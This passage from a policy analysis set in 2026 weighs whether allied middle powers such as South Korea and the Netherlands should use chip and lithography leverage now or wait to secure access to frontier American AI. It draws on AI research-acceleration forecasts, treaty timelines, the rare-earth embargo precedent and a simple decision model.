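| Technology deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea, 2025 | Cooperation, including sites in Britain's case | Plans for investment and joint work, without guaranteed access | No sign of it |
| Pax Silica, from December 2025 | Cooperation on supply chains | Membership | No sign of it |
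| Mythos for fifteen countries, 2026 | Nothing known | Access for less than two weeks | No; Anthropic made the offer |
| End of the June controls | No known threat | Fable within three weeks, Mythos later | Probably not much |
| British model testing, autumn 2026 | Expert testing that helps American developers | Restored access for testers | Possibly |
| September appeal and Paris call | Political support for common rules | Pledges from some companies | No; it signed neither |

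One interpretation is that allied leverage has peaked, and that allies cooperated when their help was most valuable but got very little for it. They joined American deals and groups while Washington was still recruiting partners, without asking for guaranteed access in return. Washington then took their access away with little thought for them, and by August State Department officials had drafted a letter discouraging partners from joining overlapping groups.

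The hardware market is hard to reconcile with the view that allied leverage has already peaked. Lithography machines and memory were both scarce in 2026, so losing either would have hurt the United States more that autumn than a year earlier. Apart from the Emirates, no ally had won anything in early 2025 that it could no longer get in late 2026. Allies may have missed their best opportunity, but the record doesn't yet contain a request that would have succeeded in 2025 and failed a year later.

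It is still plausible that some allies' leverage has peaked. Taiwan's is probably already falling as chip factories open in Arizona. Britain included its data-centre sites in a broad deal with few guarantees, and a country whose main asset is a quick grid connection may find it worth less in two years.

On a more hopeful reading, allied leverage is still rising because governments have only begun to use it. The number of countries behind the September appeal grew by about half in five weeks. Companies signed the Paris call, and ministers began to talk openly about coalitions. Winter-Levy observes that many governments have yet to make a serious move, which would leave a lot of bargaining power unused.

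Allies can give AI more attention without gaining leverage. A halt in ASML's shipments would hurt the United States no more than before, however much time the Dutch cabinet spends on AI. Greater attention could help convince Washington that the Dutch would halt them, but nothing allies did after June made that threat more believable. They asked for testing, standards and incident reports, which they could have requested without any leverage.

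Greater awareness of AI can even weaken an ally's position. Leicht pointed out that a government that understands AI will want American models more, and presented this as a benefit for the United States. Suppose South Korea thinks access to the best models is worth 20 units a year and then learns that it is worth 60. It now has reason to bargain much harder, but it should also be willing to concede up to 60 units to avoid being left out. Unless it has also prepared a threat or an alternative, it may end up conceding more.

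The bleakest interpretation is that allies never had much leverage and always depended on American goodwill. It explains why the administration's reasons for ending the June controls had little to do with allies, and why Britain recovered its testing access without threatening anyone. It also fits the Dutch experience with ASML before 2025, since the former American officials Dylan interviewed remembered valuing the alliance more clearly than they remembered fearing retaliation.

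But goodwill is a poor explanation of who got what. If it decided these outcomes, Britain and Japan should have done much better than the Emirates. Instead, the Emirates used money and energy to win the clearest concession of the period, and Britain's testers lost access to a model they had just helped to test. The United States also put effort into Pax Silica, and its officials cared which other groups the members joined, which they would not have done if they thought the members had nothing to offer. The administration evidently wanted something from its partners, even if it didn't expect to give much in return.

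The record suggests that allied leverage varied by country. Suppliers of scarce hardware seem to have had substantial leverage in 2026 but did not tie it to access. Countries that offered mainly support, sites or expertise relied more on American interests that happened to match their own. This conclusion is tentative because nearly all the evidence for the suppliers' leverage comes from markets rather than negotiations.

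South Korea would be the most informative test. Its memory chips were scarce in 2026, a cut-off would hurt within months, and one of its companies may have figured in the decision to issue the June order. As far as the public record shows, South Korea has never offered dependable deliveries in return for guaranteed access. If it did and Washington refused, the sceptics would have their first strong evidence.

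## Whether to press now or wait

South Korea could make such an offer this winter, or it could keep selling memory chips for another year and see how AI develops. The choice depends on how soon the United States will gain a decisive advantage, if any state ever does, and how long allies need to negotiate an agreement and carry it out. A year's delay matters little if that advantage is twenty years away, but if it is only one year away, it is already too late for some agreements.

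### How soon AI could take over AI research

Most people who expect a decisive advantage think it will come from AI systems that improve AI. The most detailed evidence on how far this has gone is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, had staff working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks.

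According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI use accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. People still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant.

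Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details would help other developers go faster. The estimate also relies on tests that are easy to mark, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

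Naam disagrees most sharply, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than the well-known forecasts assume. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, so he and METR studied different companies. They may both be right, since an assistant can speed up a researcher without being able to finish a long project alone. But a runaway lead probably requires AI that can do most of the work itself.

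Forecasts of advanced AI moved much earlier in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the same three forecasters reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI that a company would rather keep than the world's best human researchers. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of the speed-up they now inferred at less than 4 percent.

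The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Scher and colleagues cited experts whose median dates ranged from 2028 to 2033. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which estimated a 50 percent chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. That is a harder test, and such estimates have quickly moved earlier since then. These forecasts vary too much to give a government a deadline. It can reasonably treat automated AI research in 2027 as a serious possibility, though the forecasters who consider it probable changed their minds within three months.

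Even then, the United States might never gain a decisive advantage. Fearon's doubts about overcoming nuclear countermeasures would still apply, and other sceptics cited in the article think that spies would soon erase any lead. Lifland and colleagues themselves expect that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model too. An army also can't use new ideas until they have gone through procurement and production. If the sceptics are right, allies don't have to worry about a decisive American lead, only about the slower process in which American firms replace what the allies sell.

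### How long agreements take

The time needed for a treaty varies enormously, as three well-known cases show.

| Treaty | Talks began | Signed | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I, on American and Soviet nuclear weapons | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 12½ years |
| Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | About 2 years |
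| New START, on American and Russian nuclear weapons | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | Under 2 years |

The two quick treaties built on earlier work. Governments had already agreed a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985, and the negotiators of New START could adapt inspection methods that their predecessors had spent years arguing over. Nobody has comparable experience of inspecting AI. If talks opened in January 2027, a treaty as quick as New START would take effect in October 2028, and one as slow as START I would take effect in mid-2039.

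An access agreement needs no inspectors in military bases, so it should take less time. Britain recovered its testing access within weeks, while a common position among the chip suppliers might take one to two years. Carrying out an agreement adds time if the parties must first build something it depends on. Brookings reports that Japan's Noetra project aims for its first broad model around fiscal year 2028 and a model for robots around 2030. Brookings concludes that governments should start now but need not succeed within months.

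If AI automates AI research in 2027, only simple deals and deliveries from existing stock would be completed in time. If it happens in 2033, almost everything except a treaty on the scale of START I could be in place. The short forecasts are therefore a reason for allies to ask for less, as well as to ask sooner.

### The window for restraining AI

Besides losing leverage, a government that waits could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett lists fifteen developments that could take that ability away. They fall into four groups: governments lose track of the chips, limits on training stop working, someone creates a catastrophically dangerous model, or politics gets in the way. He judges five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible.

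Much of Barnett's argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, which inspectors could find, but the finished model can run on a few. A government that waits until after training may therefore have to watch a vast number of small clusters instead of some large data centres. Developers are also learning to train models across many separate sites, which could hide even the training. Nobody knows which model or shipment of chips would be one too many, so Barnett advises acting before there is clear evidence.

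Barnett writes mainly with the United States and China in mind, and middle powers control only some of these developments. Canada can keep a register of the chips on its soil. The number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast, and every data centre built in exchange for access adds to it, so hosts could make monitoring a condition of the deal. The Netherlands and Japan can help keep chipmaking concentrated by refusing to sell equipment to countries that would reject inspection. Their interests coincide with Barnett's advice, because a second source of lithography machines would weaken Dutch leverage and give inspectors more to watch.

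A middle power couldn't stop an American laboratory from training a dangerous model and might not hear of the model until later. Barnett also thinks that restraint is most feasible if Washington and Beijing agree and bring their allies along, and that this becomes harder as more countries go their own way. But registering chips and developing ways to monitor them use hardly any leverage, so allies gain little by delaying either.

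### The case for waiting

A government that waits a year will know more. METR's assessment changed forecasts within a week, and McCandlish promised Anthropic's own analysis soon afterwards. By late 2027 it should be clearer whether the speed-up has continued and whether other developers are seeing it too.

New information can also change what an ally should ask for. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the systems behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased internal models. An ally that had insisted in 2025 on access to every model sold to American firms would have no claim to those. If companies increasingly keep their most valuable models to themselves, access to the same models as American customers will secure less than it once seemed to. An ally can reduce this risk by signing for two years instead of twenty, or by including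 a right to reopen the terms.

If the United States' own window is shrinking, as Stanford FSI assumes, and open models stay close to the frontier, American officials might also offer more next year to keep a country from choosing alternatives.

Another reason to wait is that a supplier who uses a chokepoint encourages its customers to find alternatives. In 2010, China mined about 97 percent of the world's rare earths, which are used in strong magnets and other products. That year it cut its export quota by about 40 percent, to roughly 30,000 tonnes. In September, after a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese patrol ships near disputed islands, shipments to Japan stopped for about two months, although Beijing denied ordering an embargo. Japan released the boat's captain within weeks. The prices of many rare earths rose roughly tenfold by mid-2011.

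Buyers then looked for other supplies. Japan set aside ¥100 billion, about $1.2 billion at the time, for recycling, substitutes and new mines. A Japanese trading company and a state agency put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian producer, and an American company reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California. China's share of mining fell to about 60 percent by 2020, and Japan's dependence on Chinese supplies fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent.

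However, China lost its leverage over rare earths slowly and only in part. Prices collapsed once the panic passed, and the owner of Mountain Pass went bankrupt in 2015. China kept most of the refining. When it restricted exports again in 2025, fifteen years after its first attempt, some foreign car factories had to stop work within weeks, and Washington lifted several of its own export restrictions as part of the settlement.

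This case matters most to the Netherlands. American firms are already replacing some of what Taiwan and South Korea sell, so pressure from those two countries might speed that up only a little. No American company is close to replacing ASML, and a Dutch embargo could persuade Congress to fund a rival. A lithography machine is much harder to copy than a mine, but Washington could keep paying after the crisis, whereas the private investors in Mountain Pass did not. A private request for guarantees in return for dependable supplies would give Washington far less reason to spend the money than a cut-off or a public threat would.

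### Putting adoption first

Leicht and Ball want middle powers to concentrate on adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies, where they think the race is still open. Middle powers have working bureaucracies and industries to transform, which poorer countries often lack, and they don't need to spend money trying to catch up. Adoption also brings benefits that don't depend on a later president keeping a promise. For example, a Dutch hospital that uses AI well next year will have treated more patients by 2030, regardless of what the US government does then.

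Using AI every day could also help officials bargain, because they would have a better idea of which models they need and how much harm an interruption would do. But the heavy use that Davidson recommends in his Forethought essay as protection against a cut-off would also make a cut-off more harmful. For the same reason, Barnett counts a society's dependence on AI among the developments that make restraint harder.

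Adoption doesn't remove the need for an agreement. The first question on Leicht and Ball's own list is which contracts, technology and institutions could durably guarantee access to imported AI. They also ask how governments will support people when income moves from wages to capital and from their economies to the countries that build AI. A country could adopt AI faster than any other and still lose much of the gain and the tax revenue abroad. Leicht and Ball describe adoption as the work of a generation, but there may be only a few years left to secure an agreement.

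An ally can start adopting AI now and bargain at the same time, as long as it can still change suppliers. To keep that option, public bodies could store their data in formats that other models can read and test an open model on the same work as their main one. This would cost money, and the open model would sometimes fall short, but the country would enter negotiations with more experience and less need for a deal.

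### What a year's delay is worth

In an invented example, South Korea has a 50 percent chance of winning terms worth 40 if it presses now, for an average of 20. If it waits a year, it will know better what to ask for and will have a 60 percent chance of terms worth 50, for an average of 30, but only if the window is still open. If the chance of that is *p*, waiting is worth 30*p*, which exceeds 20 only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

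A forecast that AI will soon automate AI research doesn't by itself settle whether to press now or wait. Suppose Seoul thinks there is an even chance that this happens within the year, and an even chance that it would then end Seoul's leverage. The window has a 75 percent chance of staying open, so waiting is worth 22.5, slightly more than pressing now. For a country whose leverage is already falling, such as Taiwan, next year's terms might be worth only 40. Waiting would then be worth 24*p*, or 18 at 75 percent, so Taiwan should press now.

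The basic example assumes that South Korea can ask only once. In practice it could press now, fail and try again next year. If the first attempt did no damage, pressing now would always be better, because South Korea would get two chances instead of one. The rare-earth case suggests that the first attempt might do some damage. It could make the second attempt less valuable and weaken South Korea in unrelated disputes where it would have used the same leverage.

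| If South Korea presses now | Average value | Waiting is better if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| It gets one attempt | 20 | 67% |
| It gets one attempt and loses 5 in other disputes | 15 | 50% |
| It can try again with full leverage | 20 + 15*p* | Never |
| It can try again with half the leverage | 20 + 7.5*p* | 89% |
| It can try again with half the leverage and loses 5 in other disputes | 15 + 7.5*p* | 67% |

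How a state presses therefore matters as much as when. A quiet offer that South Korea could repeat next year belongs near the third row, where there is no reason to wait. An embargo belongs near the second, where waiting makes sense even if the window is only slightly more likely to stay open than to close. A government could make the offer now and keep the embargo for later. This example leaves out the risk that pressing early produces a bad contract that shuts out a better one.

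### Steps that help in most futures

Some preparations are worthwhile whether middle powers press now or wait. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment describe four scenarios, based on how fast frontier AI improves and how far the best systems are ahead of open or cheap ones. They call these Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World, and note that the world could move from one to another. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. American developers stop others from copying their models, security agencies push to restrict them, and the June restrictions turn out to be the start of a lasting system.

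A government can judge a proposed step by asking what it would be worth under each combination. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Step | Fast progress, large gap | Fast progress, small gap | Slow progress, large gap | Slow progress, small gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect and improve a chokepoint | Very useful | Useful | Very useful | Some use |
| Train officials to test and use AI | Useful | Very useful | Useful | Very useful |
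| Keep public services able to change models | Some use | Very useful | Some use | Very useful |
| Prepare contract terms and a response to a cut-off | Very useful | Some use | Very useful | Some use |
| Spend $500 billion on a frontier model | Probably too late | Little use | Possibly useful | Little use |

The Carnegie article finds chokepoints valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. Its example is Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone could know how important they would become. The Netherlands could do something as ordinary as helping ASML hire engineers and expand its factories. Such spending pays off even if no state gains a decisive advantage, because ASML's machines earn money anyway.

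Preparing for negotiations requires even less. South Korea could decide this winter which models its hospitals and banks need most, draft the terms it wants and work out which shipments it could delay. None of this would commit it to a confrontation, and it would save some months if Seoul later decided to press hard.

### Signs that should change the decision

A government that waits should say in advance what would end the wait. Otherwise each new report will look like a reason to keep studying the question.

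| Sign | What an ally should do |
|---|---|
| Several developers find AI doing important research without people | Press now, and ask for things that can arrive within months |
| The speed-up fades, or real-world data go on looking as Naam describes | Take more time over the terms |
| Developers or governments agree to slow down and let others check | Use the extra time for larger agreements |
| Washington begins to write permanent rules on which foreigners get which models | Press before the rules are final |
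| American buyers place large orders with a new supplier of memory or lithography | Press at once if that supplier competes with the ally's own |
| Queues for allied chips and machines get longer | Hold out for better terms |
| Open models fall further behind the best American ones | Seek access sooner, since the alternative is getting worse |

The third sign is uncertain. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive for developers to slow down, while President Trump opposed it. Allies would learn little from a promise to slow down unless someone could confirm that the companies were keeping it.

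The first sign may be hard to see from abroad. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and no other change in pace, but that this reading is untenable once unreleased models are included. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published that judgement in November, so an ally relying on public reports would have learned of it almost four months late, about as long as Finke's notice period for leaving a treaty. Allied governments could therefore ask now for their own testers to see such data as it comes in. Britain's testers already have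 a working relationship with the companies, and the request would use up very little of an ally's leverage.
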